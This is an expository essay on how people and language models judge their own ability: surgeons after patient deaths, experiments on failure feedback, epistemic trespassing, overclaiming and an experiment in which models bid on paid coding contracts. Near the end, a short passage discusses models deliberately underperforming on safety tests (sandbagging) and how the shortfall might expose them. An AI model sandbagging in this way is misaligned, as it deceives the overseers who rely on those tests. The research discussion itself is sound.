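To avoid these problems, Bennett and Snyder recommend looking only at the last few operations. They did this for more than 111,000 liver transplants in the United States and found almost no sign of learning from failure. After a patient died within a day of a transplant, the next patient at the same centre was, if anything, more likely to die within a day, by about 0.7 percentage points compared with a base rate of about 1%. But the records identified only the centre, not the surgeon, so a different surgeon may have performed the next transplant.

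The two studies of heart surgeons do agree about the effect of deaths among colleagues' patients. In Park's results, each such death raised the odds of survival by about 3%, close to the figure from Massachusetts, and there was no sign of a turning point. Surgeons may well have learned from deaths that had no personal consequences for them. Hospitals may also have responded to a death by changing equipment or procedures, which would help every surgeon there. KC and colleagues had no information about what surgeons knew of each other's cases.

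### Choosing patients after a death

Surgeons' results can also change because their patients change. If other doctors hear of several deaths and send their easier cases elsewhere, the surgeon's results will worsen even if she operates as well as before, unless the medical records fully capture how much harder her remaining cases are. If the hospital protects her by giving her easier patients, her results will improve even if she has learned nothing.

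Both research teams looked for such changes. KC and colleagues found no significant correlation between a surgeon's past patient deaths and the measured risk of her patients. In California, the survival rate of a surgeon's patients in one period didn't predict how many operations she did in the next or how risky they were. These checks cover only the risks that hospitals record. KC and colleagues concede that some surgeons' patients or working conditions may have become more dangerous in ways the researchers couldn't see. That would produce both early and later deaths, and make the early ones look like a cause of the later ones.

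A surgeon's choice of patients can reflect what she knows about her own limits. A surgeon who loses two frail patients and then refers the next one to a colleague may have learned where her competence ends. If so, she has become better at choosing what to attempt, like Sosa's hunter. But researchers who adjust for patients' risk miss this improvement, because they compare her results only with those expected for the patients she kept. In Massachusetts, surgeons could also go back to stopping the heart for patients they thought unsuitable for the new technique, and the data don't include those operations.

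The checks suggest that surgeons did not become more selective after deaths, but the checks could miss a small change. A surgeon who turned away a few patients in two years would hardly affect the average.

### How little a death reveals about skill

A surgeon might have good reason not to change her opinion of herself after one death. Suppose she thinks her death rate with a new technique is equally likely to be 2% or 6%. One death should raise her estimate of the chance that her rate is 6% to 75%, but about 26 survivors in a row would bring it back to 50%. If she had three deaths in 92 operations over ten years, about the average in Massachusetts, she should put the chance at 40%, so a decade of results would barely help her tell which rate was hers.

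A heart surgeon can learn more by finding out how each patient died than by counting deaths. The totals are much poorer feedback than a forecaster gets from a rain gauge, even though each of the surgeon's failures is far worse.

Park also interviewed 25 surgeons and physicians, whose accounts suggest that patient deaths can raise or lower doctors' estimates of their own ability. One surgeon recalled severe bleeding after an operation that might have been due to his technique, and said "my ego made me look at all the other possible options". Another said that repeated failures would make him doubt whether he deserved to be a surgeon. Looking for other explanations protects a self-assessment that may be too high, while doubt after repeated failures could produce one that is too low. Either reaction might stop a surgeon from learning, so you can't tell from worsening results whether she has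 become overconfident or lost confidence.

### Told that they were wrong

In an experiment, researchers can give people the same information after a failure as after a success, which is impossible in an operating theatre. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019) did this in *Not Learning From Failure* by asking questions with only two possible answers, so people who were told they were wrong knew the right answer as surely as people who were told they were right. In one version, which Eskreis-Winkler describes in *Oops!*, more than 300 telemarketers answered ten questions about customer service.

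On a later test, people had learned less from hearing that they were wrong than from hearing that they were right, even when they had an incentive to learn. They did not have this difficulty with other people's failures. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach concluded that people stop paying attention when they fail because failure threatens their self-esteem. This resembles what KC and colleagues found among surgeons, although the failures here did not involve deaths.

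The scoring may have exaggerated the effect. *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)*, published in *Psychological Science*, points out that people who have learned nothing may repeat their first answer, which counts as correct if they were originally right and incorrect if they were originally wrong. Suppose two people each learn from the feedback on six questions out of ten and repeat their first answers on the other four. The one who was originally right every time will score ten and the one who was originally wrong every time will score six, although they learned the same amount. An experiment in the commentary reproduced the effect without giving any feedback.

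In their *Reply*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach accept that consistency explains the results in some versions of the task but deny that it explains the original results. For consistency to explain those, participants would have to think they should stick to their first intuition even after learning something new, and the researchers argue that the original task gave participants no reason to think so.

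Other researchers have since reproduced the basic result. *Learning from failure* (2024) reports six preregistered experiments with 1,306 people. In three that varied whether the message focused on the person, failure feedback impaired learning. The replication doesn't settle the dispute about scoring if the new experiments share the same flaw.

Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2022), in *You Think Failure is Hard?*, add that failure is also harder to interpret because its information is less direct. When a question has only two possible answers, a person who gets it wrong can just switch to the other, but a surgeon whose patient has died may have dozens of decisions to reconsider, and perhaps none of them was wrong.

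In *Failure to Learn From Failure Is Mitigated by Loss-Framing and Corrective Feedback*, Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) used two preregistered experiments with 520 people to test when the effect weakens. People had less trouble learning from failure when the researchers framed the task in terms of losses or gave feedback that corrected the error. Having something at stake may therefore help people pay attention. Keith and colleagues also argue that in many real settings failures are too serious to ignore. Surgeons have something at stake when a patient dies, but they seldom get corrective feedback, because a death doesn't show what they should have done instead.

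## Experts and beginners who judge outside what they have learned

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for his campaign against nuclear weapons. In the 1970s he began claiming that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer as well as the common cold. With the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron, he reported in 1976 that 100 patients with terminal cancer who took the vitamin lived about four times as long as 1,000 earlier patients at the same hospital.

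A clinical researcher would have worried about that comparison, because the treated patients may have been less ill to begin with. The Mayo Clinic later assigned patients at random to vitamin C or a placebo and found no benefit, though its patients swallowed the vitamin, while Cameron had given some of it by injection. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) recounts that Pauling held to his view and accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science. The makers of vitamin C tablets helped to pay for his campaign.

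Like the chess players, Pauling got clear feedback and stayed confident. But the players overrated themselves at a game they had practised for years, while Pauling's excellent record was in a different subject from the one he was judging.

### Questions that belong to two fields

Ballantyne, a philosopher, calls people like Pauling epistemic trespassers ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). They are competent to make good judgements in one field but also pass judgement in another where they lack that competence. Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, which may be very narrow. An expert has enough evidence to answer those questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret it.

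An expert in this sense can still be wrong. Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken. A trespasser who reaches the right answer does so only by luck, like Sosa's hunter when she shoots drunk in a storm and hits her target.

Ballantyne thinks most trespassing is harder to recognise than Pauling's and happens on what he calls hybridized questions, which people can answer well only by combining evidence or skills from several fields. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers studied free will mainly with definitions and thought experiments. Then neuroscientists and psychologists began to publish evidence about how decisions arise in the brain. A philosopher who had been an expert on whether people are free could therefore become a trespasser without changing her subject or forgetting anything.

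Ballantyne thinks an expert who notices that a question falls partly outside her field usually has two reasonable choices. She can learn the other field, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did with the neuroscience of free will, or she can stop holding confident answers to the question. If she does the latter, she can still investigate the question without making up her mind, or make conditional claims, such as what would follow if the neuroscientists were right.

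He argues that she knows the other field has relevant evidence or skills that she lacks. Judging without them is not a reliable or responsible way to answer the question. So she has a reason to lower her confidence, unless she has a good reason to think her case is an exception. What she has learned concerns how she reached her answer and doesn't bear directly on whether it is true.

One might object that nobody ever has all the evidence. Ballantyne considers a mechanic who knows two good tests for an engine fault, one that takes five minutes and one that takes hours. If the short test finds no fault, she can reasonably believe the engine is fine without running the long one. If the short test's all-clear is right 95% of the time, she should be 95% confident. The long test might raise or lower her confidence, but she should expect it to stay at 95% on average, so knowing that the long test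 exists is no reason to change it.

Ballantyne agrees about the mechanic but thinks the trespasser differs because she has no reason to believe that her own field's evidence is enough. The disagreement is therefore partly about track records. The mechanic knows how often the short test is right, but a chemist may not know how often treatments that make chemical sense help patients. Most drugs that look promising in the laboratory fail in clinical trials. If only 10 in 100 treatments with equally good chemistry worked, a chemist who felt 80% sure of each would be overconfident by 70 percentage points, even if she had made no mistake in the chemistry.

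### Three defences of trespassing

A trespasser may say that the other field has no relevant evidence or skills. Ballantyne accepts this defence against astrologers, who know many things he doesn't but have no reliable method. Usually, though, an outsider is badly placed to decide that a field is worthless, and one who studies it long enough to show this is no longer trespassing. Ballantyne says many philosophers from other specialties have told him that a central problem in his own was a waste of time.

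Ignorance of a field can also make it seem less substantial than it is. In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, Ballantyne and Dunning describe a survey led by Stephanie de Oliveira Chen on when people dismiss scientists' conclusions. Distrust of scientists on subjects such as vaccines and nuclear power was heavily concentrated among people who lacked basic knowledge of the scientific method. They tended to think that scientists could say whatever they liked and used data mostly for show. The survey can't show that ignorance caused the distrust, because people who already distrusted scientists may have had little interest in learning how scientists work.

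The trespasser may instead claim that her own evidence settles the question. Ballantyne replies that she would then need to explain why informed people are still arguing. This challenge is fair, but it is a weak test because people sometimes keep arguing after someone has found the answer. A better test is whether her evidence depends on anything she can't judge. A mathematician who finds an arithmetical error in a medical paper can be sure of the error without knowing any medicine, but she can't be sure that the treatment fails, because the paper's conclusion may still hold once the error is corrected.

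Ballantyne expects one of trespassers' most common defences to be that their skills transfer to the other field. The biologist Richard Dawkins, for example, has suggested that he doesn't see what expertise philosophers of religion could have that scientists like him lack. Even if he is right about the skills, a trespasser would still need to know the other field's evidence. The experiments on transfer give the defence based on skills some support when the two fields are close, and much less when they are far apart.

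In an experiment that psychologists first ran in 1908 and repeated in 1941, schoolboys shot at a target under water. Light bends at the surface, so boys who aimed at where the target appeared to be would almost certainly miss. The experimenters explained this principle to only one of two groups. When they changed the depth of the target, the principle still held, and the boys who had learned it needed fewer shots to hit the target.

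People apply what they have learned much less dependably when the subject changes. Gick and Holyoak gave people a puzzle about medicine and another about warfare with the same underlying solution. People who solved one often failed to solve the other because they didn't see the similarity. Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not do similar ones with pencil and paper at school.

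People may also apply a skill where it has no use. Researchers included this question among ordinary arithmetic problems: there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, so how old is the captain? About three-quarters of the pupils gave a number. One who answered 36 said the problem was easy because he "only had to add". He added correctly, and his confidence came from knowing how to add.

A study by Samuel Wineburg found that expertise can also help people judge outside their specialty. He asked historians and high school students to explain the Battle of Lexington, which opened the American Revolution, from incomplete and conflicting documents. The historians who specialised in America did best, but the other historians did much better than the students because they too asked who had written each document and why.

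Part of a skill may transfer to another field, but it is hard to know how much. Suppose a chemist answers 95% of yes-or-no questions in chemistry correctly, while an educated person with no training in chemistry or medicine gets 55% right in either field. If a tenth of the chemist's 40-point advantage carries over to medicine, she should expect to get 59% right there, and if half carries over, 75%. Her record in chemistry is the same in both cases, so she can't use it to determine which figure is right.

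A chemist could find out whether she is competent in medicine by answering medical questions and checking the results. Ballantyne compares an expert who judges outside their field to a classical pianist who says he can play jazz in the style of Oscar Peterson without ever having studied it. We should ask the pianist to sit down and play. The chemist could easily start with old medical examination papers. Her results would show whether she knew the textbook answers, but not whether she could judge an open question.

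### Replies to Ballantyne

Some philosophers think that experts are justified in crossing into other fields more often than Ballantyne allows, because many fields overlap. For example, a cancer specialist might recommend a bone marrow transplant for a patient whose main doctor specialises in blood diseases. The main doctor could reject the advice because she knows that the patient can't absorb enough food to be eligible. She can do this without claiming to know more about cancer, because she knows enough to understand the recommendation and also knows something about the patient that it left out.

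On this view, an expert's authority outside her own field depends on how much the two fields share and on the particular question. A lung specialist can correct a pharmacist about a drug the specialist prescribes every day, but she has much less standing on other drugs. This view fits the evidence on transfer well and seems better than distrusting every judgment experts make outside their field. However, the expert still has to judge where the two fields stop overlapping.

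People far outside a field sometimes solve its problems too. In his book *Range* (2019), the journalist David Epstein describes how the drug company Eli Lilly posted online 21 problems that its own chemists had failed to solve. Outsiders, including a lawyer, solved just over a third of them. These successes don't show that the outsiders knew their limits, because even people who had badly misjudged their ability could freely submit proposals. Experts reviewed the proposals, so wrong answers did little harm.

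Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* is about who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. If the members of a field decide, they can dismiss any outside critic as a trespasser. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to enforce Ballantyne's rule on others, but it matters less to someone who wants to check her own confidence, because she only needs to know how often her answers would be right.

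Experts' duties outside their field may also depend on how urgent the question is. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that experts from outside epidemiology had different duties during the coronavirus pandemic than they have on other scientific questions. Conduct that would be irresponsible on questions about vaccination might have been obligatory on questions about the new virus. But a duty to speak doesn't make the speaker more reliable, so an outsider who was right to offer an analysis could still be wrong to feel confident in it.

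Levy and Varley (2026), in *Mind the guardrails*, accept that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they think a trespasser must also know how and to whom she ought to defer. Deferring, in their sense, means taking others' opinions and the shape of the debate very seriously and being careful when dissenting. People learn most of this through long experience in a field, so a trespasser almost never knows how to do it.

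Levy (2024) explains in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* why outsiders can't easily use a rule to tell when experts are judging outside their competence. An outsider can find out that neuroscientists should defer to physicists about brain scanners, but it is much harder to learn how far they should defer, and the right pattern differs between fields and even within them. She can also find out that most specialists agree, but not easily whether they have good reasons to. Scientists have to rely on one another's work, so some dependence is healthy, and it takes expertise to recognise when there is too much.

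This account fits someone like Pauling, who was certainly clever enough to understand a clinical trial but may not have known how heavily a randomised trial should count against a comparison with old hospital records. It also implies that the missing knowledge is hard for an outsider to notice, because giving an objection too little weight doesn't feel like a mistake, whereas people usually know when they don't understand an equation.

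Ballantyne proposes working with someone from the other field, who can test an answer and say whether it sounds right. He calls this an easement, after the legal right to cross another person's land. He admits that a trespasser may not be able to tell whether her partner is representative of the field. Pauling had a medical partner, Cameron, but Cameron also believed in the treatment.

Trespassing often harms people other than the trespasser, which may help it persist. DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, argues that trespassing is wrong because it abuses an expert's authority and neglects the vulnerability of novices. A patient who sees a Nobel Prize winner recommend a vitamin cannot easily tell that the prize was for unrelated work. If she gives up a better treatment, his error harms her, and he may never hear of it.

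Courts can rely less on an expert witness's sense of her own limits if other people check whether she is testifying outside her field. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that judges, lawyers and jurors can often recognise such a witness from her credentials and track record, and that judges should keep such witnesses out. On this view, it isn't enough for the witness to say that she is no longer speaking as an expert.

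### Claims to know invented terms

Ballantyne attributes trespassers' confidence to the Dunning-Kruger effect, which is hard to measure. Most studies of transfer test whether a skill has carried over but don't ask people whether they think it has. A simpler way to detect misplaced confidence is to ask people about things that don't exist. Any claim to know about them must be false, so the researcher doesn't need to measure anyone's true ability.

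In one study from *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015), 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Twelve of the terms were real, such as "inflation" and "home equity". The researchers had invented the other three: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more knowledge they claimed of the invented terms, even after the researchers controlled for actual financial knowledge.

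People tended to make these false claims about subjects in which they felt expert. Those who thought they knew a lot of biology claimed to know invented biological terms, such as "meta-toxins", and the same held for other subjects. So a general habit of boasting can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers warned people that some of the terms were invented, those who felt expert still claimed more knowledge of them than others did, even though the warning gave anyone who only wanted to impress the researchers a good reason to hold back.

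To find out whether feeling expert causes the false claims, Atir and colleagues gave one group an easy quiz on American geography, another group a hard one, and a third no quiz. People learned little or no geography from the easy quiz, but those who took it rated their knowledge of the subject higher and were then more likely to claim familiarity with places that don't exist, such as Monroe, Montana.

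This experiment is probably the closest parallel to the trespasser. Answering a few familiar questions correctly raised people's opinion of their knowledge of a whole subject, and they relied on that opinion to answer questions where it didn't apply. The parallel is limited because the quiz and the invented places both concerned geography, while Pauling moved from one science to another. Claiming to recognise a town also had no consequences, and someone might be more careful if she had to give directions to it.

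A real course teaches people something and also makes them feel more expert. Atir and Dunning (2025) found that an introductory finance class increased students' claims to know invented financial terms, relative to a control class. The control class matters because students might claim more knowledge by the end of any term, whatever they had studied. Similarly, the half-hour art lecture in Stone and Opel's experiment raised students' confidence as much on the slides where it helped them little as on those where it helped them a lot.

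Counting only false claims can overstate the harm a course does, because a student can make more of them while getting better at telling what she knows. Suppose that before a course she claims to know 40 of 100 real terms and 10 of 100 invented ones, and afterwards she claims 70 real ones and 20 invented ones. Her false claims have doubled, but her discrimination has improved, since the gap between real and invented terms has grown from 30 points to 50. Of the terms she claims to know, 78% are now real, compared with 80% before.

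Genuine expertise seems to reduce false claims of knowledge. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (2024), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning combined 17 of their own studies and found that people who knew more about a subject claimed less knowledge of invented terms in it. They describe this protection as modest, and it was greatest among people who considered themselves experts. Comparisons of experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology showed the same pattern, as did an experiment that varied how much people knew.

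They also found that knowledgeable people judged more automatically whether they knew a term, while less knowledgeable people deliberated. Deliberating may mislead beginners. A beginner who sees "annualized credit" knows both words and can work out a possible meaning, which she may mistake for having seen the phrase before. Someone who has worked with loans for years would expect to recognise a standard term at once, so if she doesn't, she has evidence that the term is wrong.

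Learning therefore increases both the feeling of expertise, which makes false claims more likely, and actual expertise, which makes them less likely. The result from the finance class suggests that early lessons raise the feeling faster than they build the knowledge that would restrain it. If so, people would be most likely to make false claims after they have learned enough to find the vocabulary familiar but before they have learned which terms belong to it. To confirm this, researchers would have to follow the same students from their first lesson to real expertise.

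### Confidence that carries over from the last task

Confidence in one judgment can carry over to another within seconds. In *Confidence Leak in Perceptual Decision Making*, Rahnev, Koizumi and colleagues (2015) showed people displays of red and blue Xs and Os. They asked which letter and which colour was more common, and how confident people were in each answer. People who were confident in their answer about the letter on a given display tended to be more confident in their answer about the colour too.

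Confidence also carried over from one trial to the next. Rahnev and colleagues ruled out the possibilities that people were just repeating their last rating or that their attention rose and fell over time. People who were better able to limit this carryover also judged their own accuracy better.

Such a leak can do harm even if a person's average confidence is right. Suppose she gets 70% of the colour judgements right, regardless of how she does on the letters. If she reports 75% after a confident letter judgement and 65% after a doubtful one, her average is still 70%, but the differences between her reports are unrelated to which colour judgements are correct. Her Brier score rises only from 0.21 to 0.2125, so she would probably never notice.

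Rahnev and colleagues explain confidence leak as the result of a sensible assumption that the world is stable. If the light is good enough to see one thing clearly, it is usually good enough to see the next. Carrying confidence forward helps when successive tasks share whatever made the last one easy, but it misleads people when the new task is difficult for a different reason. A chemist who has just solved three chemistry problems may approach a medical problem with the same confidence, even though what made the chemistry easy for her doesn't help with the medicine.

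That extension is speculative because the experiments involved simple visual judgements made seconds apart, while a scientist's belief that she understands another field may last for decades. To connect the two, we need to know how brief feelings of confidence become a lasting opinion of one's own ability.

In *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* (Rouault, Dayan and Fleming, 2019), participants alternated between two simple visual tasks in short blocks. The tasks varied in difficulty, and only some included feedback on whether answers were correct. At the end of each block, participants chose the task they thought they had done better on, and could earn a bonus based on their performance on it.

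People could tell the easier task from the harder one without any feedback. Their confidence in individual judgements helped predict how well they thought they had done overall, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy and speed. People seem to judge their overall ability partly by adding up how confident they felt along the way.

Participants in these experiments also rated themselves lower on tasks without feedback than on tasks with it, although they had done just as well. This counts against the idea that people become overconfident whenever nobody corrects them. An expert's high confidence in an unfamiliar field must therefore have some other source, such as her success in her own field or how easily she can apply familiar methods.

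If a person judges her ability by how sure she felt, any error in that feeling will affect her judgment. The pupil who found the question about the captain's age easy would count it as a success. After twenty such questions, he might think himself good at a kind of problem he had never solved. Rouault and colleagues tested each opinion of ability on the task that had produced it, so their experiments don't show whether people apply such opinions to new tasks. The results of the easy geography quiz suggest that they do, at least within a subject. Infants, by contrast, didn't carry their caution over to a new posture, and attempted impossible slopes moments after refusing them in an old one.

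### Skilled at one part of the job

Experts can judge outside what they have learned without leaving their own profession. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure of his assessments, but learned that they predicted almost nothing. He went on to spend much of his career documenting errors in human judgement, while Gary Klein studied experts such as fire commanders, who often made good decisions without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two tried to work out when each of them was right.

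Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition under two conditions. The cues the expert can see must be regularly connected to what happens later, and the expert must have had a real chance to learn those connections through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fires and sick newborns meet the first condition because they give early signs of what is coming, which experienced fire commanders and nurses learn to read. The long-term future of a country's politics may offer no such signs, however long someone studies it.

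An environment can be regular and still uncertain. A poker player never knows the next card, but the odds stay the same, so she can learn to judge a hand well. Keren had proposed similar conditions for calibration among bridge players. The first condition, regularity, matters especially to a person trying to find her limits, since practice can't teach her to predict something that the available cues don't predict.

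Feedback can also confirm a false skill. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about a physician who was admired for predicting which of his hospital patients would develop typhoid. He examined them by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he was giving them the disease. Each correct prediction would have made him and his colleagues more confident in his intuition.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that her intuition is valid. A person can build a convincing story from poor cues as easily as from good ones. If Kahneman and Klein are right, an expert deciding whether to trust a hunch should ask whether she has had the chance to learn this particular kind of judgement.

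Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. A therapist may have learned to anticipate how a patient will react to a remark, because she sees the reaction at once. She gets far less feedback on her predictions of how the patient will be doing in ten years. A financial analyst may judge a company's business well but have no skill at judging whether its shares are too cheap, because that also depends on what other investors already know.

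The parts of such a job are done in the same office, with the same vocabulary and under the same job title, so nothing marks where the skill ends. Clients may make this worse by asking for both kinds of judgement in one conversation. An analyst who has just explained a company's accounts correctly will sound just as authoritative, and probably feel it, when someone asks whether to buy. Following Ballantyne's rule wouldn't alert her to the problem, because no other group of experts has the evidence she lacks.

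Some professionals seem to know where their competence stops. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests for judgements outside their area. They work with standard methods, get clear feedback, face direct consequences when they are wrong, and know that other people understand the neighbouring problem better. The observation is informal and doesn't separate these possible causes, so it can't show that the consequences taught them their limits. Forecasters in St. Louis made logically impossible judgements when researchers asked them about rain over an area, so even forecasters don't always recognise an unfamiliar question.

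Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), shows that a specialist's knowledge may add little when the cues are poor. Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They answered questions about their own specialty and about regions or subjects outside it, so Tetlock could compare specialists with well-informed non-specialists on the same events.

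The specialists were hardly more accurate than the non-specialists. Both groups did better than undergraduates who had only brief background notes, but worse than simple statistical rules that extended past trends. Some knowledge evidently helped, but further study of a region added little accuracy.

A specialist on China forecasts events in Brazil about as well as a specialist on Brazil does. This offers little reassurance to people who judge outside their field, because it means only that both specialists should be unsure. It does weaken the assumption that confidence is safer within one's field than outside it. In the later forecasting tournament, too, people's ratings of their own expertise on a question did not predict their accuracy or calibration.

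Tetlock also divided forecasters by how they reasoned. Some explained most events with one large idea, while others drew on many smaller ones and changed their minds more readily. The first group did worst on long-range questions within their own specialty. Tetlock suggests that their knowledge gave them more material to support what they already believed.

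## Language models that bid for paid tasks

Researchers can give a language model the same task again with no memory of its earlier losses, which they can't do with a surgeon or a trader. They can also ask it to estimate its chance of success before every task, check its work automatically and repeat the exercise hundreds of times. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, used these advantages to test whether a model judges its own ability better after failures that cost it money.

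Before models attempted a task, Barkan and colleagues asked how confident they were of succeeding. Most earlier studies asked after the model had answered, which is too late for an agent deciding whether to take on a job.

### Nine contracts

In their central experiment, the model plays a software contractor. It reads a contract to write a short program, states its chance of success, and accepts or declines. If it accepts, it writes the program and gains a simulated $1 if the program passes every test, but loses $1 if it fails any. The model then sees the result and its total earnings before the next contract. Each conversation has nine contracts.

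The researchers drew the contracts from two pools: 271 tasks that every tested model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. For two models released later, they replaced the tasks that no longer fit. Nine tasks, each solvable or unsolvable, can form 2⁹ = 512 sequences, and each sequence appeared once. Exactly half of the contracts at every position were therefore solvable, regardless of which earlier ones were solvable.

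A model that accepts everything will average 4.5 successes and 4.5 failures in nine contracts, and earn nothing. A model that declines everything also earns nothing. If p is the chance of success, accepting a contract brings an expected gain of

$$p\times 1-(1-p)\times 1=2p-1$$

which is positive only when p is above 50%. At 60% the model should expect to gain 20 cents, and at 40% to lose 20 cents. If it could tell exactly which tasks it would solve, it would accept half of them and earn $4.50 on average.

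The earlier results stay in the conversation, and a model could learn from them that it fails about half of these tasks, so its stated chances of success should average about 50%. The failed tasks may also have something in common that would help it recognise others it would fail. But the model never finds out whether it could have fulfilled a contract it declined.

### Fewer contracts rather than better ones

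Barkan and colleagues tested Llama models from Meta, GPT models from OpenAI up to GPT 5.1, and Claude models from Anthropic up to Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI and Anthropic have since produced newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so the results don't cover their latest models.

The models responded very differently to failure. GPT 4.1 hardly lowered its stated chances of success, kept accepting contracts and earned about nothing throughout. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became somewhat less overconfident, and by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of the contracts it was offered. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 improved their profits most. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, although it is more capable than some of them. At the ninth contract, every model's average stated chance of success was still above 50%.

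The researchers measured discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a model states a higher chance of success for a randomly chosen task it can solve than for a randomly chosen task it can't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With experience, this score rose a little for most models, stayed the same for Sonnet 3.5 and fell for several smaller models. Barkan and colleagues conclude that profits rose mainly because the models accepted fewer contracts, and that choosing better ones contributed much less.

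A model can earn more without getting better at telling the tasks it can solve from those it can't. Suppose it gives 50 contracts a 90% chance of success and can solve 35 of them, and gives another 50 a 70% chance and can solve 15. Both figures are above 50%, so it accepts all 100 and breaks even. After some failures, it lowers both figures by 25 points, to 65% and 45%. It now accepts only the first group, gaining $35 and losing $15 for a profit of $20. Its AUROC is still 0.70, and its average stated chance of success, 55%, is still above the actual rate of 50%.

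A model that declined half of its contracts at random would still break even, so caution alone would not have earned a profit. The models profited by using a ranking of contracts that they could already produce before their first failure. They had not benefited from it earlier because they accepted too many contracts. People given calibration training also learned to lower their confidence more readily than to recognise their weak spots.

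The experiment gave the models more help than people usually get, and more than the chess players or store managers got. Barkan and colleagues told the models in the opening instructions that accepting a contract and failing it "indicates that you were overconfident", and reminded them with every new offer to reflect on past results. They didn't run a version without this advice, so the experiment can't show how much the models would have learned from failure alone. GPT 4.1 barely changed despite the advice, so the advice didn't ensure that a model would learn.

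Every failure cost $1, so the experiment leaves open whether the models would have learned more from a $10 penalty, or just as much from the word "incorrect".

### Consistent choices from inflated estimates

Barkan and colleagues tested whether the models' decisions followed the probabilities they stated. They sorted each model's decisions by how much it had earned so far and looked for the probability threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. Nearly all decisions fitted such a threshold, so the models chose badly because their estimates were too high, and only rarely because they acted against them.

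The thresholds were above 50%, which the researchers interpret as aversion to risk. At the threshold p, accepting and declining should be equally attractive:

$$p\,u(w+1)+(1-p)\,u(w-1)=u(w)$$

Here w is the model's earnings so far, and u(w) is the value its choices imply for them. Suppose a model with no earnings accepts a task only when its stated chance of success is above 75%. If we set u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1, then u(−1) is −3, so losing a dollar counts three times as much as gaining one. A high threshold also explains why a small drop in confidence could produce many refusals. If most of the stated chances lie between 75% and 85%, lowering them all by ten points makes the model refuse most tasks.

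Barkan and colleagues call these decisions approximately rational, given the estimates. That is fairly lenient, because any threshold between 0% and 100% yields a u that rises with earnings, so the models could hardly have failed this part of the test. They were told to maximise profit, and with accurate estimates a 50% threshold does that.

But a high threshold makes sense for an agent that overestimates its chances. If a model succeeds at only half of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success, it should demand more than 80%. The physicians' cutoffs for pneumonia raised the same difficulty. The instructions to decline any contract on which the model was "not confident" may also have raised the thresholds.

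### Short tasks and long ones

In a simpler experiment, the models estimated their chances of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, with no contracts and no earlier results to look at. Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the instructions warned that a later failure would be a very costly mistake. Most did better than chance at giving higher estimates to the tasks they could solve. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and better at telling which tasks they could solve. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

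In both experiments, the researchers switched off hidden reasoning, the text that some models produce before they answer. Otherwise a model could have solved a short task before stating its chance of solving it. Because of this restriction, the results may understate what these models could do if allowed to reason before answering.

The third experiment avoided the problem by using 499 long tasks, in which a model had to repair a fault in an existing software project. The model could take up to 70 actions per task, such as reading files and running commands, and after each action it estimated its chance of eventual success. Barkan and colleagues tested ten models or settings, and expected the estimates to improve as each model saw more of the task.

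All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. They quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to complete, which at first improved their discrimination, or how well their confidence separated successes from failures. Then their confidence also gradually rose on tasks they were going to fail, and discrimination fell below its starting level. For several of these models, it recovered when the researchers asked for a final estimate of the finished work. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this test, became substantially less overconfident as it worked, though most OpenAI models got better at separating successes from failures. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than those without it.

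The Sonnet models' estimates rose as they worked, which would fit the models becoming more confident because they had done a lot rather than because they had made real progress. The experiment did not test what caused the rise.

Better self-knowledge in a model would also carry risks. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed attempt to break into a computer can expose the attack, so a model that can predict its own failures is more useful to a criminal. They also discuss models that might deliberately score below their ability on a safety test. Suppose such a model is aiming for 50 out of 100 and predicts that it can solve every question. It attempts 50 and deliberately gets the rest wrong. If it solves only 60% of those it attempts, it scores 30, and the shortfall might reveal the deception.

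### Newer models and harder tasks

Studies from 2026 show that models are not always overconfident. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to forecast their success on 93 software repairs. Each then completed between 75% and 81% of the repairs. Five had been underconfident, three of them by more than 13 percentage points, and only Google's Gemini 3 Pro had been overconfident.

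*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder repairs, which required changes to about four files on average. One copy of a model attempted the repair, and another copy estimated the chance of success before, during or after the attempt. Every model was badly overconfident.

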